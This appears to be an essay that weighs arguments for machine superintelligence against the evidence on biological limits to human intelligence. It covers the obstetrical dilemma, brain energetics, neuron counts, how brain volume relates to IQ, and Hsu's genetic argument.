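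Newport accepts that AI can beat people in some fields, since he praises systems that win at games and predict protein structures. He objects to the prospect of one machine that far surpasses people in general. As a claim about what two companies can do now, his objection may be right, depending on the evidence about their methods, but it gives no reason to think superintelligence impossible. People who don't know how to build something usually can't know that it is impossible to build, and the failure of one method doesn't show that others will fail. Newport himself stresses that language models are only one part of AI.

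Other prominent researchers doubt current methods but believe in the goal. Hassabis said at the World Economic Forum in Davos in January 2026 that existing systems were "nowhere near" human-level AGI (Fortune, 2026). Later that year, he said that AGI was possible within five years, according to The Decoder's *Deepmind's Hassabis sees humanity in the foothills of the singularity*. LeCun thinks large language models are not a path to human-level intelligence, but he wants to build AI that can learn to exceed people at anything they do.

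Newport dismisses self-improving AI too quickly, since the age of an idea is not evidence against it. To refute the idea, he would have to show that the proportionality thesis fails, for instance because each improvement makes the next one harder to find. But his remark that nobody knows whether superintelligence is possible is a fair challenge to those who treat it as certain. Chalmers's arguments from the brain and from evolution show at most that a machine could equal a person. Concluding that a machine could outdo everyone at everything still requires extrapolation.

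## Anatomy and fossils: whether childbirth limits the human brain

One way to support that extrapolation is to explain why human intelligence stopped where it did. The popular explanation is childbirth, and the argument runs:

1. Bigger brains are more intelligent.
2. The birth canal limits the size of a newborn's head.
3. The size of the newborn's head limits the size of the adult brain.
4. Nobody gives birth to a computer, so machines have no such limit.

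If the steps about people are true, the female pelvis limits human intelligence, and the human level doesn't show how intelligent a mind can be. Brain size and test scores are only weakly related among people, so the first step needs separate evidence. The steps about birth are claims about anatomy, and anthropologists have argued over them for more than sixty years.

### Washburn's obstetrical dilemma

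The human pelvis is a ring of bone that a baby has to pass through during birth. The two hip bones meet at the front in a joint called the pubic symphysis, and each joins the sacrum at the back, near the base of the spine. Frémondière, Haeusler and colleagues (2024) explain in *Obstetrical Constraints and the Origin of Extended Postnatal Brain Maturation in Hominin Evolution* that the top opening, or inlet, is short from front to back, so the head has to enter it sideways or at an angle. Lower down, the canal is longer from front to back, so the head has to turn to get out.

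In obstructed labour, the baby gets stuck despite strong contractions. Grunstra, Zachos and colleagues (2019), in *Humans as inverted bats*, cite estimates that this happens in as many as 3–6% of births worldwide. Without surgery it can kill both mother and child, so it is odd that natural selection has not produced a wider birth canal.

Human ancestors were walking upright by at least four million years ago, but their brains started to grow only about two million years ago. Large-headed babies therefore had to pass through a pelvis that was already adapted to walking. In 1960, the anthropologist Sherwood Washburn argued that a wider pelvis would have made walking less efficient, and he called this conflict between walking and childbirth the obstetrical dilemma. He proposed that human mothers resolve it by delivering babies at a much earlier stage of development, while the head is still small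 enough to fit, which would also explain why newborns are so helpless.

### Whether wider hips make walking harder

Washburn's explanation relies on a lever. When a walker lifts one foot, the body's weight tips the pelvis towards the unsupported side. Muscles on the outside of the standing hip, the abductors, pull it level again. The hip joint is the pivot, so in a simple static model

abductor force = weight × (distance from hip joint to the body's midline ÷ distance from hip joint to the muscles' line of pull).

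If these distances are 10 cm and 5 cm, the muscles must pull with a force twice the weight they balance. If wider hips increase the first distance to 12 cm and nothing else changes, the force must be 2.4 times the weight.

In 2015 Anna Warrener and colleagues compared hip width with the energy used in walking and running in a small group of American college students, and found no correlation. Martin Haeusler and colleagues later reanalysed the data and found that women whose hip sockets were further apart did use slightly more energy. Grunstra, Betti and colleagues (2023) review both results in *There is an obstetrical dilemma* and argue that we should expect only a weak relationship. Over four million years, natural selection would have removed most pelvic shapes that were bad for running, and Warrener's volunteers were recreational runners, who are unlikely to have the worst of the remaining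 shapes. The criticism of the sample is reasonable, but the argument also makes the hypothesis hard to test on living people, because a weak correlation and no correlation would both be consistent with it.

Computer models can test hips that no living person has. Stansfield, Egner and colleagues (2026), in *Did energy costs of walking limit the evolution of a larger human birth canal?*, simulated walking with different body dimensions. Making the pelvis 20% wider raised the energy used by the hip abductors by about 10%, as the lever predicts, but the whole body used only about 1% more because other muscles did less work. Leg length had 2.5 times as much effect as pelvic width.

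Gildee and Kramer (2026), in *Testing the limits*, used recordings of ten adults walking to model the effect of hip width, increasing and decreasing the distance between the hip joints by 20% and 40%. The abductors worked harder in wider hips, but the total energy used by the muscles stayed within the ordinary range of differences between people. Wider hips could still require some extra energy, and even a small amount can matter over thousands of generations. But the model kept everyone's original gait, and real people with wider hips would probably adjust their steps and save some energy.

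In a summary from the University of Vienna, Stansfield suggests that the important disadvantage was fatigue. Abductors that have to work harder at every step may tire sooner on a long journey, even if the body as a whole uses hardly any more energy. Her simulations measured energy use and muscle activation, not endurance, so this is still a hypothesis. Saving energy now looks like a poor explanation for the narrow birth canal on its own.

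### The pelvic floor

Grunstra and colleagues (2023) defend a broader version of the dilemma, in which walking is only one of several pressures on the pelvis. Another comes from the pelvic floor, the muscles and connective tissue that close the bottom of the ring. In other primates these muscles evolved mainly to move the tail, but in upright humans they hold up the abdominal organs and, during pregnancy, the fetus. A wider canal leaves a larger gap for them to span, which increases the risk of incontinence and of prolapse, in which organs sink into or through the vagina. Both conditions can reduce a woman's chance of having more children, and in the past they were probably sometimes fatal.

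The largest body of evidence on whether childbirth limits the human brain comes from genetics. In *The genetic architecture of and evolutionary constraints on the human pelvic form*, Xu, Kun and colleagues (2025) trained a deep-learning model to measure the pelvis in X-ray scans from UK Biobank, a British health database. They searched the genomes of 31,115 people and found 180 places where genetic variants are associated with differences in pelvic shape. Because the database also includes medical records, they could examine childbirth, walking and the pelvic floor in one population. Many earlier studies had a few hundred people and covered only one of the three.

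Women with wider inlets were more likely to have had a prolapse, with an odds ratio of 1.21 (a ratio of 1 means no difference). Genetic variants for narrower canals were associated with more emergency caesareans and with labour obstructed by the shape of the mother's pelvis, but not with labour obstructed by the baby's position. This is the expected pattern, because a narrow canal should cause the first kind of obstruction but not the second.

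The results for movement were mixed. People with larger canals reported walking more slowly and had more hip arthritis, but less back pain and less knee arthritis. All these effects are small. The participants were aged 40 to 80 and of white British ancestry, so the study is a limited guide to the young women of the distant past on whom natural selection acted.

In *Insights into Neanderthal development, childbirth, and locomotion from the Palomas and Dederiyeh pelves*, Zollikofer, Ponce de León and colleagues (2026) digitally rebuilt the pelves of two Neanderthals, a young woman from Spain and an 18-month-old infant from Syria. They compared the woman with two other adult Neanderthals and 112 modern adults. Neanderthal pelves were wider from side to side and shorter from front to back, and the muscles that swing the leg had different leverage. Yet the birth canal was larger in females than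 in males to about the same degree as in modern humans. If walking had fixed the size of the canal, one would expect it to differ between species built to walk differently.

Zollikofer and colleagues also found that modern women have wider canals because the heads of their thigh bones are smaller and part of the hip bone is more slender, which leaves more room inside the ring. Their hip joints are not further apart for the size of their pelvis, so a wider canal need not lengthen the lever in Washburn's explanation. Zollikofer and colleagues conclude that the main conflict was between childbirth and the pelvic floor. But muscle does not fossilise, and they had only three adult Neanderthals, so they had to infer the role of the pelvic floor largely from living women.

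Whether walking or the pelvic floor kept the birth canal narrow matters little for the argument about AI, because a computer needs neither. The argument depends much more on how rigid the canal's limit on brain size was.

### How the cliff-edge model works

In 2016 Philipp Mitteroecker and colleagues published a mathematical model of why obstructed labour persists. Grunstra (2026), in *Humans are not unique*, explains the reasoning, which goes roughly like this:

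1. Larger newborns are more likely to survive, and a smaller canal gives the mother's organs better support. So evolutionary fitness, meaning success in leaving descendants, rises gradually as the fit between head and canal gets tighter.
2. Once the head is too large for the canal, fitness drops sharply. This is the cliff edge.
3. Babies and pelves vary, so the tightness of the fit follows a bell curve across the population.
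4. Natural selection moves the whole curve towards the edge for as long as the gain to the births that remain safe exceeds the loss from those that go over.
5. The curve comes to rest with its average short of the edge and its tail beyond it, so some births always fail.

A simplified calculation shows how little pressure this takes. Suppose that each standard deviation of extra tightness adds a fraction *s* to fitness, that fitness is 1 at the edge and that it is zero beyond it. If the average birth is *k* standard deviations short of the edge, the population does best when

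φ(*k*) = *s* × Φ(*k*),

where φ(*k*) is the height of the bell curve at the edge and Φ(*k*) is the share of births on the safe side. The left side is the loss from moving the curve slightly closer to the edge, and the right side is the gain. If *s* is 5%, the balance falls about two standard deviations short of the edge and 2% of births are obstructed. If *s* is 10%, the figure is about 4.5%, within the range of the worldwide estimates.

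The argument rests on a model rather than direct observation, as Grunstra and colleagues acknowledged in 2023. It does fit the medical evidence that pelvic floor problems increase steadily with the size of the birth canal, whereas a baby too big to fit through it is a sudden disaster.

In this model, the birth canal makes large heads riskier but doesn't set a maximum size for them. If larger newborn heads had brought a bigger advantage, they would have evolved despite more obstructed births, or canals would have widened despite the damage to the pelvic floor. The canal is unlikely to be a fixed limit if it can widen as heads grow, and Xu and colleagues found some evidence that the two have evolved together. Genetic variants associated with a wider adult head also tend to be associated with a wider pelvic inlet, though the correlation is only 0.22.

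### Tight births in other animals

If the birth canal were a special obstacle to human intelligence, one might expect an unusually tight fit between a human baby's head and the canal. Textbooks have long said the fit is unusually tight, relying on a diagram based on the primatologist Adolph Schultz's work in the 1940s. Torres-Tamayo, Schlager and colleagues (2026), in *Comparative primate analysis shows that humans are not unique*, point out that Schultz's method applied human landmarks to every species, measuring from the pubic symphysis to the top of the sacrum. In other primates the sacrum sits higher, so the narrowest part of the canal is further down the bone, and the method makes their canals look roomier than they are.

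Torres-Tamayo and colleagues measured the pelvic inlet again in three dimensions, using 130 adult females from 29 species and the heads of 40 newborns. In non-human primates, the inlets were on average 11% smaller than when measured with the old method. Humans still had the tightest fit of any living ape, because their newborns have large heads and their inlets are small for an ape of their size. Several other primates had a much tighter fit. The ratio of newborn head size to inlet size was 1.92 in squirrel monkeys and 1.87 in cotton-top tamarins, and bushbabies also had heads larger than the inlet.

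Those babies can get out because the fit between head and pelvis can change during birth. Many emerge face first, which presents a smaller outline. In squirrel monkeys, the ligaments of the pelvis loosen so much during labour that the area of the inlet doubles. Frémondière, Thollon and colleagues (2022) report in *Dynamic finite-element simulations reveal early origin of complex human birth pattern* that the human pubic symphysis widens by only about 3 mm, and they link this rigidity to the stresses of walking upright. Mammals can therefore evolve ways to deliver a head that doesn't fit the resting pelvis, but walking upright may have kept humans from evolving a pelvis that loosens as much as a squirrel monkey's.

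A tight fit is also an imperfect measure of danger. Japanese macaques have a fairly tight fit, yet Torres-Tamayo and colleagues cite a group in which researchers recorded no birth-related deaths in 27 years. The ranking of apes also depends on where one measures. Another team measured lower in the canal and found that chimpanzees have about as tight a fit as humans. Torres-Tamayo and colleagues preferred the inlet because the sacrum can tilt during labour and widen the lower canal by an amount that nobody has measured in most species.

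Grunstra looked beyond primates and found difficult births across placental mammals, including wild ones. Some species have them at least as often as humans. Babies too large for the birth canal are particularly common in species whose young are big and well developed at birth. Most of these animals neither walk upright nor have large brains for their size. Obstructed labour is therefore poor evidence that human intelligence in particular had reached a barrier.

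### The mother's energy supply

In 2012 Holly Dunsworth and colleagues proposed that a mother's energy supply, much more than her pelvis, limits the size of her newborn. A fetus needs more energy every week, and they argued that labour begins when it needs more than its mother can supply. Cordey, Webb and Haeusler (2023), in *Take it to the limit*, give the proposed ceiling on a mother's energy use as about 2.1 times what her body uses at rest when she is neither pregnant nor breastfeeding.

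Nelson (2016) sets out the case for this idea in *The Obstetrical Dilemma*. If the pelvis forced human babies out early, human pregnancies should be short. But they last about 38 weeks, compared with 32 to 34 in chimpanzees and 37 in gorillas, and are longer than expected for a primate of our size. Xu and colleagues also found no association between the shape of a woman's pelvis and the length of her pregnancy. Even Grunstra and colleagues, who defend the dilemma, accept that human pregnancy has not become shorter. They think the conflict Washburn described is real but his solution is wrong, at least if it means a shorter pregnancy.

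The energy hypothesis is also disputed. Cordey and colleagues object that the ceiling comes from a single study with a small sample. *Cooperative Breeding as a Likely Early Catalyst of Human Evolution* adds that mothers reach their maximum sustained energy use while breastfeeding, not during pregnancy. If so, a pregnant woman still has some capacity in reserve, and it is unclear why her energy supply would force labour to start. Grunstra and colleagues see no need to choose between the explanations. The size of the fetus, the mother's energy supply and the birth canal probably evolved together, because a baby has to be compatible with all of them.

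The dispute matters little to the argument about AI. If Dunsworth is right, the popular argument is wrong to blame the mother's pelvis rather than her metabolism, but neither constrains a computer.

### From the newborn's head to the adult brain

The weakest step in the argument that childbirth limits the human brain is from the size of the newborn's head to the size of the adult brain, because most human brain growth happens after birth. Nelson puts the brain of a human newborn at about 400 cubic centimetres, 2.7 times the volume of a newborn chimpanzee's, and the brain of a human adult at 1,300 cubic centimetres. Frémondière and colleagues put the adult chimpanzee brain at 369 cubic centimetres.

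| | Newborn brain (cm³) | Adult brain (cm³) | Newborn as share of adult | Growth after birth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human | 400 | 1,300 | 31% | 3.3 times |
| Chimpanzee | about 150 | 369 | about 40% | 2.5 times |

Other estimates of brain size at birth, as a share of adult size, are similar. Grunstra and colleagues give at most 30% for humans and 40–65% for the great apes, while Frémondière and colleagues give 28% for humans and an average of 43% for other primates. So about 70% of human brain growth happens after birth, compared with about 60% in chimpanzees.

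Adult brain size is brain size at birth multiplied by the growth that follows. A human newborn whose brain grew to only 2.5 times its size at birth, as a chimpanzee's does, would have an adult brain of about 1,000 cubic centimetres. If it grew to four times its size at birth, the adult brain would be 1,600 cubic centimetres, although the head passing through the birth canal would be no larger.

Fossils suggest that this flexibility is old. Frémondière and colleagues simulated births in australopithecines, upright walkers that lived roughly two to four million years ago and had adult brains of only 420 to 459 cubic centimetres. They tested newborn brains of 110, 145 and 180 grams in seven reconstructions of three fossil pelves. The largest head never fit through. The middle one passed through the bare bones in six of the seven reconstructions, but in none when soft tissue was included. The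 smallest head passed through with soft tissue in five of the seven.

A brain of 110 grams is about a quarter of the adult size, close to the human proportion. If the simulations are right, birth was already tight when adult brains were little bigger than a chimpanzee's, and adult brains then roughly tripled. Bodies and pelves also grew in that time, so the birth canal changed too. Still, a tight canal did not prevent a large increase in brain size. *Cooperative Breeding as a Likely Early Catalyst of Human Evolution* disputes the timing, because clear fossil signs of the human pattern of brain growth appear millions of years after upright walking. On that view, the canal may have become a serious problem only later, as brains grew.

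Neanderthals are another problem for the popular argument. Their birth canals were similar to ours, yet Nelson gives their average brain volume as 1,435 cubic centimetres, about 10% more than the human average. A birth canal like ours evidently allows adult brains larger than today's average.

The birth canal could still limit the adult brain indirectly. If it restricts growth before birth, more of the growth has to happen afterwards, when others must feed and protect the helpless child. *Extended parental provisioning and variation in vertebrate brain sizes* argues that the energy parents can give their young limits brain size in vertebrates generally. If so, a bigger human brain would require more food and more years of care, whatever the shape of the pelvis.

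Steven Piantadosi and Celeste Kidd suggested that difficult births could have made people more intelligent. In their 2016 model, helpless babies need intelligent parents, intelligent parents need big brains, and babies with big brains must be born earlier, when they are more helpless. Nelson objects that the same model allows evolution to go the other way, towards small brains and long pregnancies, and Piantadosi and Kidd claimed only to have shown that the runaway process is logically possible. But the model shows that a narrow birth canal need not limit intelligence.

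### What the argument about machines needs

Brains stop getting bigger when a slightly larger one would no longer do more good than harm. The birth-canal argument needs a biological limit on brain size, but it would work just as well if the real limit were the pelvic floor, the mother's energy supply, the long years of childcare or the energy that an adult brain uses. Computers are limited too, by chips and electricity for example, but their designers can buy more of both without putting a mother or child at risk.

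The argument fails if brains stopped growing because extra intelligence no longer brought any advantage, since removing the biological costs would then not have produced cleverer people. Cleverer foragers may have stopped raising more children than their neighbours, which would not rule out minds that are better at physics. Alternatively, extra brain tissue may have stopped producing extra ability. This would be a more serious problem for people who expect larger machines to be more intelligent, although it might apply only to brains built like ours.

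Deaths in childbirth do not prove that greater intelligence was still an advantage. Such a dangerous trait would probably not have persisted without some benefit, but the benefit may have been larger babies, which survive better for reasons unrelated to intelligence. Mammals with small brains also have obstructed births. To find out why human brains stopped growing, researchers have to study how much energy brains use and what benefits extra size brings.

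## Brain measurements: other biological limits and the link between size and intelligence

The human brain is about 2% of the body's weight but uses about 20% of its energy at rest. In newborns the share is about 65%. According to Scientific American's *The Physical Limits to Genius*, communication accounts for four-fifths of the energy use of the human cortex, the folded outer layer involved in reasoning and language. A person who burns 1,500 calories a day at rest uses about 300 of them on the brain. A brain twice as large that used the same energy per gram would need another 300 a day, roughly the calories in a sandwich. That is a small amount for someone with plenty of food, but a forager had to find it every day, even in years when food was scarce.

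In 1995 Leslie Aiello and Peter Wheeler suggested how human ancestors could fuel a larger brain. Their expensive-tissue hypothesis is that, because the gut also uses a lot of energy, a species that switches to richer food can manage with a smaller gut and use the energy saved to support a larger brain. Humans fit the pattern, with a large brain and a small gut for a primate of our size. But when Ana Navarrete and colleagues compared 100 mammal species in 2011, they found that those with larger brains did not have smaller guts. The trade-off may have happened in human evolution, but it doesn't seem to be a general rule.

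The neuroscientist Suzana Herculano-Houzel gives more weight to cooking. Great apes spend about 9% of their calories on their brains and forage for up to eight hours a day, so they have little time to gather food for a bigger brain. Cooking releases more calories from the same food. Herculano-Houzel believes it allowed our ancestors to go from perhaps 40 billion neurons (nerve cells) to 86 billion, starting about 1.5 million years ago. Skulls preserve a brain's volume but not its cells, so the neuron counts for extinct species are estimates.

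If food was the main limit on brain size, that limit no longer applies to most people in rich countries. But their descendants will evolve larger brains only if larger brains still lead to more surviving children.

### Wiring, noise and heat

A neuron sends signals along a thin fibre called an axon. Larger brains have longer axons, so signals take more time to arrive. Thicker axons are faster, but speed rises only with roughly the square root of width. Doubling an axon's width doubles its energy use but raises its speed by only about 40%.

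If a brain doubles in length, width and height, its volume grows eightfold. An axon that crosses it becomes twice as long, so its signals must travel twice as fast to arrive in the same time. Without myelin, a fatty sheath around some axons, the axon must be four times as wide to double the speed, so it uses eight times as much energy and fills 32 times the volume. With myelin, speed rises roughly in proportion to width, so the axon needs to be only about twice as wide. It then fills about eight times the volume, which leaves no room for additional axons in the larger brain.

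Across species, larger brains reflect a compromise in which signal delays are longer, each neuron connects to a smaller share of the others, and wiring takes up more of the volume. They also have more specialised areas, which reduces the need for long connections. The neurobiologist Mark Changizi sees this specialisation as a way of coping with size rather than a sign of intelligence.

Smaller neurons would shorten the distances, but they are noisier. A neuron fires when gates in its membrane, called ion channels, let charged particles through. Heat alone can open a single channel, so a neuron relies on many channels acting together. Simon Laughlin, a neuroscientist at Cambridge, and his colleagues calculated that axons become impossibly noisy at about 150 to 200 nanometres wide. The brain's thinnest axons probably already fire by accident about six times a second, and slightly thinner ones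 would do so more than 100 times a second.

A larger brain would also be harder to cool. Doubling its dimensions would give it eight times as much tissue but only four times as much surface, so it would depend more on blood flow to carry heat away. Laughlin doubts that any of these problems sets a hard limit. In Scientific American's *The Limits of Intelligence*, an earlier version of the same article, he expects "a law of diminishing returns" instead.

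His noise calculation is the closest thing in this research to a physical limit on brains, but it only limits how thin an axon can be. Two brains with equally thin axons can connect them differently, so the calculation doesn't limit how well a brain can think. The biologist Gerhard Roth points out that honeybees, octopuses, crows and mammals have all arrived at the same basic circuits for tasks such as vision and navigation, which may mean that little room for improvement remains. But all these circuits are made of neurons, so the similarity is evidence that the arrangement suits neurons. It may not suit computers, which send their signals by other means.

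### Counting neurons instead of weighing brains

An African elephant's brain weighs about three times as much as a human's, so weight alone is a poor guide to intelligence. Researchers have tried dividing a species' brain weight by the weight expected for its body size. Humans come first on this measure, with a brain about 7.5 times the expected weight. But capuchin monkeys score higher than great apes, whose behaviour is more flexible.

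Herculano-Houzel counts neurons instead. She dissolves brain tissue into an even suspension of cell nuclei, stains those that belong to neurons, counts a sample and multiplies to estimate the total. *The elephant brain in numbers* (Herculano-Houzel, Avelino-de-Souza and colleagues, 2014) used this method on one male African elephant and reported 257 billion neurons, three times the usual human figure. But 97.5% of them were in the cerebellum, a region at the back of the brain best known for coordinating movement. The elephant's cortex had only about a third as many neurons as a human's.

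| Species | Brain weight (g) | Neurons in the cortex (billions) | Method |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human | 1,460 | 16.3 | dissolved tissue |
| Chimpanzee | 449 | 6–7 | dissolved tissue |
| Rhesus monkey | 93 | 1.7 | dissolved tissue |
| African elephant | 4,619 | 5.6 | dissolved tissue |
| Minke whale | 2,684 | 3.2 | dissolved tissue |
| Long-finned pilot whale | about 3,600 | 37.2 | samples from thin slices |

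Primates have an advantage because their neurons stay small in larger brains. According to *Cellular Composition of the Brain of a Northern Minke Whale* (Avelino-de-Souza, Patzke and colleagues, 2025), the number of cortical neurons rises with brain weight to the power 0.933 among primates and to the power 0.6 among whales and hoofed mammals. Doubling brain weight therefore means about 91% more cortical neurons in a primate but only 52% more in a whale.

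The pilot whale, a large dolphin, doesn't fit this account. In *Quantitative relationships in delphinid neocortex*, Mortensen, Pakkenberg and colleagues (2014) counted cells in small sampled areas of thin brain slices from ten pilot whales. They estimated that a pilot whale has 37.2 billion cortical neurons, almost twice the human estimate from the same method. If they are right, humans do not have the most cortical neurons, and neuron count explains our abilities no better than weight does.

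Avelino-de-Souza and colleagues think such counts are far too high. An earlier team had used thin slices to estimate 12.8 billion cortical neurons in the minke whale, four times the new figure. Avelino-de-Souza and colleagues blame small samples, since that team counted at most 215 neurons per brain. But counting about 200 neurons gives a random error of only about 7%, which is too small to explain a fourfold gap. Unrepresentative sampling spots can't fully explain it either, because the old estimate implies an average of about 11,000 neurons per milligram of grey matter, while the densest piece in the new study had only 4,510. At least one of the methods must have a large built-in error.

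The new count is close to the 2.9 billion that the formula for whales and hoofed mammals predicts, which counts in its favour. However, it comes from half the brain of a single whale, and the stain it relies on doesn't mark every type of neuron. If the stain had missed 9.6 billion neurons, the researchers would have counted them as other cells, inflating that total by only about 7%. A count of dissolved tissue from a pilot whale would be a good test, because the formula predicts about 3.5 billion cortical neurons for a brain of that species' weight, less than a tenth of what Mortensen and colleagues reported.

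The human figures are also less certain than they look. *Eighty-six billion and counting* (Goriely, 2024) points out that the usual figure of 86 billion neurons is an average from four men's brains. A later study used the same method on five older women's brains and found an average of 67 billion. For the cortex alone, the review *The uniqueness of the human brain* lists three studies with averages of 10.2, 16.5 and 21 billion. Even the lowest of these is well above the count for the elephant's cortex.

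These results support a narrower version of "bigger is smarter", in which a bigger brain may help if it has more neurons in the cortex. But researchers adopted this version partly because of the elephant. Herculano-Houzel had earlier proposed that the combined number of neurons in the cortex and cerebellum tracks intelligence best, but elephants have far more of these neurons than humans. She and her colleagues suggest that the elephant's extra cerebellar neurons control the trunk or process very low sounds. That is plausible, but researchers who keep changing the measure until humans rank first may end up with one that fits by chance.

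### Brain volume and test scores

Comparing people with each other avoids the problem of testing a whale and a human on the same scale. In 2015, Jakob Pietschnig and colleagues combined brain scans and intelligence tests from more than 8,000 people and found a correlation of 0.24 between brain size and test scores. Pietschnig, Gerdesmann and colleagues (2022), in *Of differing methods, disputed estimates and discordant interpretations*, expanded the data to more than 26,000 people and again found a correlation of 0.24 among healthy people.

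Intelligence tests set one standard deviation at 15 points. A person whose brain volume is one standard deviation above average should therefore score, on average,

0.24 × 15 = 3.6 points

above the mean. The share of the variance in scores that goes with brain volume is 0.24², or about 6%. If we pick two people at random, the one with the larger brain will have the higher score only about 58% of the time.

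The exact correlation depends on how researchers select and analyse the studies. Pietschnig and colleagues tried 432 reasonable combinations of choices and got results from 0.10 to 0.37. A 1991 brain-scan study of 20 men found 0.51, and estimates have tended to fall since. Selective publication has probably inflated the average somewhat, but poor tests lower the measured correlation, which rises to 0.31 in studies that used the best tests. *Genetic variation, brain, and intelligence differences* reports a correlation of 0.276 in a single group of 18,426 people from UK Biobank, which avoids the problems of combining many small studies. Even a correlation of 0.4, the highest estimate from an earlier meta-analysis, would mean only 6 IQ points per standard deviation of brain size.

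A correlation doesn't show that larger brains make people more intelligent. If intelligent people tend to marry people with large heads, for example, their children may inherit both traits even though neither causes the other. Comparing siblings removes this explanation, because each child inherits a random half of each parent's genes. *The causal influence of brain size on human intelligence* (Lee, McGue and colleagues, 2019) notes that earlier sibling studies, each with fewer than 100 people, had found no link, but in the paper's own larger study, the sibling with the larger brain tended to score higher.

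Genetic data provide another test, explained in a review by Lee and Morris (2025). If brain size affects intelligence, a variant that enlarges the brain should also raise test scores. A variant that raises test scores need not enlarge the brain, because it can improve the brain in other ways. Jansen, Nagel and colleagues (2020) found this pattern in *Genome-wide meta-analysis of brain volume identifies genomic loci*. All 24 of the strongest variants for brain volume affected intelligence in the same direction, which would happen by chance about once in 17 million tries. Of 243 variants for intelligence, only 151 (62%) affected brain volume in the same direction.

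Chance alone would produce agreement in half the cases. If size explains the excess, only about a quarter of the intelligence variants act through size, so most known variants that raise intelligence would not require a bigger head or a wider birth canal. The perfect score for brain volume has not fully held up, because Lee and Morris report that the pattern weakens in larger studies. They suspect that volume stands in for something else, such as the number of neurons in certain regions.

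Increasing brain size alone would be a very inefficient way to produce a superhuman mind. At 3.6 IQ points per standard deviation of brain size, a gain of 100 points would take about 28 standard deviations. One standard deviation is roughly 10% of the average brain, so the brain would be nearly four times normal size. This assumes that the relationship is causal and stays linear far beyond the size of any brain ever scanned.

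The link between brain size and intelligence fails in some comparisons between groups. Men have substantially larger brains than women, yet their average intelligence differs very little or not at all. If the link held for Neanderthals, whose brains were about 10% larger than ours, they would have scored about 4 IQ points higher than us. There is little reason to trust that estimate, because they also had heavier bodies and differently shaped brains.

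Researchers also disagree about whether human brains have shrunk recently. In 2021 Jeremy DeSilva and colleagues argued that they became smaller about 3,000 years ago, perhaps because people in complex societies could rely more on shared knowledge. Brian Villmoare and Mark Grabowski reanalysed the data the following year and found no such decline. If DeSilva is right, science and technology advanced greatly while the average brain got smaller, which would support Chollet's view that much of human ability lies in culture.

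### Hsu's argument from genetic variation

Genetics offers a different way to ask whether the best human minds are at a limit. Hsu (2014), in *On the genetic architecture of intelligence and other quantitative traits*, argues that they are nowhere near it, because nobody has ever had more than a fraction of the advantages that already exist in human DNA. The argument runs:

1. Thousands of genetic variants affect intelligence, each by a small amount. Hsu estimates about 10,000.
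2. Their effects roughly add up.
3. Each person inherits a random mixture, so almost everyone ends up near the middle, just as 10,000 coin tosses almost always give close to 5,000 heads.
4. A genome with the favourable version at every site would therefore lie far beyond anyone who has lived.

The size of the gain depends on how common the unfavourable versions are. If there are *N* sites and the unfavourable version has frequency *p* at each, the average person has *pN* of them, with a standard deviation of √(*Np*(1 − *p*)). A genome with none of them is

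√(*Np* ÷ (1 − *p*))

standard deviations above average. With 10,000 sites and a frequency of 50%, this gives 100, which is Hsu's headline figure. But he also thinks that most unfavourable versions are rare, with frequencies of about 10% to 20%, and this reduces the gain to between 33 and 50. If genes account for only half of the differences in test scores, 33 standard deviations of genetic advantage become about 24 on the scale of the scores. Hsu puts von Neumann at about 6, so the conclusion survives these corrections.

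The conclusion also holds if the number of variants is wrong by a large factor. Hsu's estimate is uncertain because it relied on a signal of about 40 genetic differences per standard deviation, and he could reduce the background noise only to between 50 and 100. With 1,000 variants instead of 10,000 and a frequency of 10%, the best genome would still be more than 10 standard deviations above average.

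Selection can take a trait far outside its natural range, and Hsu's best evidence for this comes from farming. After more than 100 generations of selection for oil content in maize, the highest and lowest strains differ by 32 times the original standard deviation, and the breeders are still making progress. Wild chickens lay about one egg a month, while farm hens lay almost one a day.

### Objections to Hsu and newer genetic results

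The most important objection is that the effects of genetic variants on intelligence may stop adding up beyond the human range. Hsu has good reasons to think that they roughly add up among living people. Relatives resemble each other in intelligence roughly in proportion to the genes they share, and simple additive models work well in cattle breeding. But geneticists measure each variant's effect in people who, if Hsu's figures are right, also have about a thousand other unfavourable variants. Removing one of them may help much less once the others are gone.

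Height illustrates the risk, since Hsu thinks about as many genetic variants affect it as affect intelligence. One standard deviation of height is about 7 centimetres, so a gain of 33 standard deviations would produce a person about four metres tall. Bones, joints and the heart would cause trouble long before a person reached that height. The brain's needs for energy, wiring and cooling could limit intelligence in a similar way.

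Some variants may also cause harm elsewhere in the body. Hens that lay every day, for example, often have weak bones because eggshells use so much calcium. If, as Hsu suggests, most unfavourable variants are harmful mutations that natural selection has not yet removed, getting rid of them should do little damage. But replacing a variant that is common because it has some benefit, such as protecting against disease, could do much more.

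It is also unclear what 30 standard deviations of intelligence would mean. Test designers set scores by comparing people with one another, and only about one person in a billion should be 6 standard deviations above average, so no test can distinguish 20 standard deviations from 30. Even if Hsu is right about the genes, we can't tell from the number what such a person could do.

Newer studies support his starting point better than his conclusion. Lee and Morris confirm that a very large number of variants each have a tiny effect on intelligence. They also describe a study that compared children's genetic scores with those of their parents, which isolates the random part of inheritance. The scores still predicted IQ about 80% as well as without this control, so most of their predictive power reflects real genetic effects. *Schooling substantially improves intelligence* also found a small within-family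 effect when it compared siblings from 392 families.

Another study that Lee and Morris review found 27 genetic sites that each affected every mental test in a set in the same direction. This suggests that some genetic advantages are broad, which matters for the claim that a single mind could be better in many fields. But all these studies measure differences among ordinary people, so they can't test what would happen if thousands of favourable variants came together in one person.

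### What a ceiling would look like in the data

If the benefit of a larger brain had a ceiling, scan studies would show extra volume adding less and less to test scores. A single correlation can't show this because it fits one straight line to everyone. Researchers would need many people with exceptionally large, healthy brains and a test hard enough to distinguish among the top scorers. Sibling studies are better at identifying causes, but they cover the same range of brain sizes.

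Comparisons between species cover a much wider range, from the monkey's 1.7 billion cortical neurons to our 16 billion or so. If the counts from dissolved tissue are right, no animal has more cortical neurons than humans, so we can't see whether the benefits of having more continue past our number. If the pilot whale really has 37 billion, the benefits may run out, or whale neurons may just do different work. Avelino-de-Souza and colleagues note that minke whale neurons have fewer branches than a giraffe's and may use much of their energy to keep the brain warm.

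Selective breeding could reveal a ceiling on intelligence directly, because progress would stop when the breeders reached it. Nobody could ethically do this with people. Even if someone did, progress might stop because heads had become too heavy or children needed too much food, and neither would limit a mind without a body. Every study described here measures biological brains, so these studies could at most show where the drawbacks of adding neurons outweigh the benefits.

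## Engineering comparisons between brains and computers

The fastest nerve fibres carry signals at about 100 metres per second, and neurons fire at most about 1,000 times a second. In *Brain Efficiency*, Jacob Cannell points out that computers are about a million times faster in both respects. Signals travel through their wires at about half the speed of light, and their clocks tick about a billion times a second.

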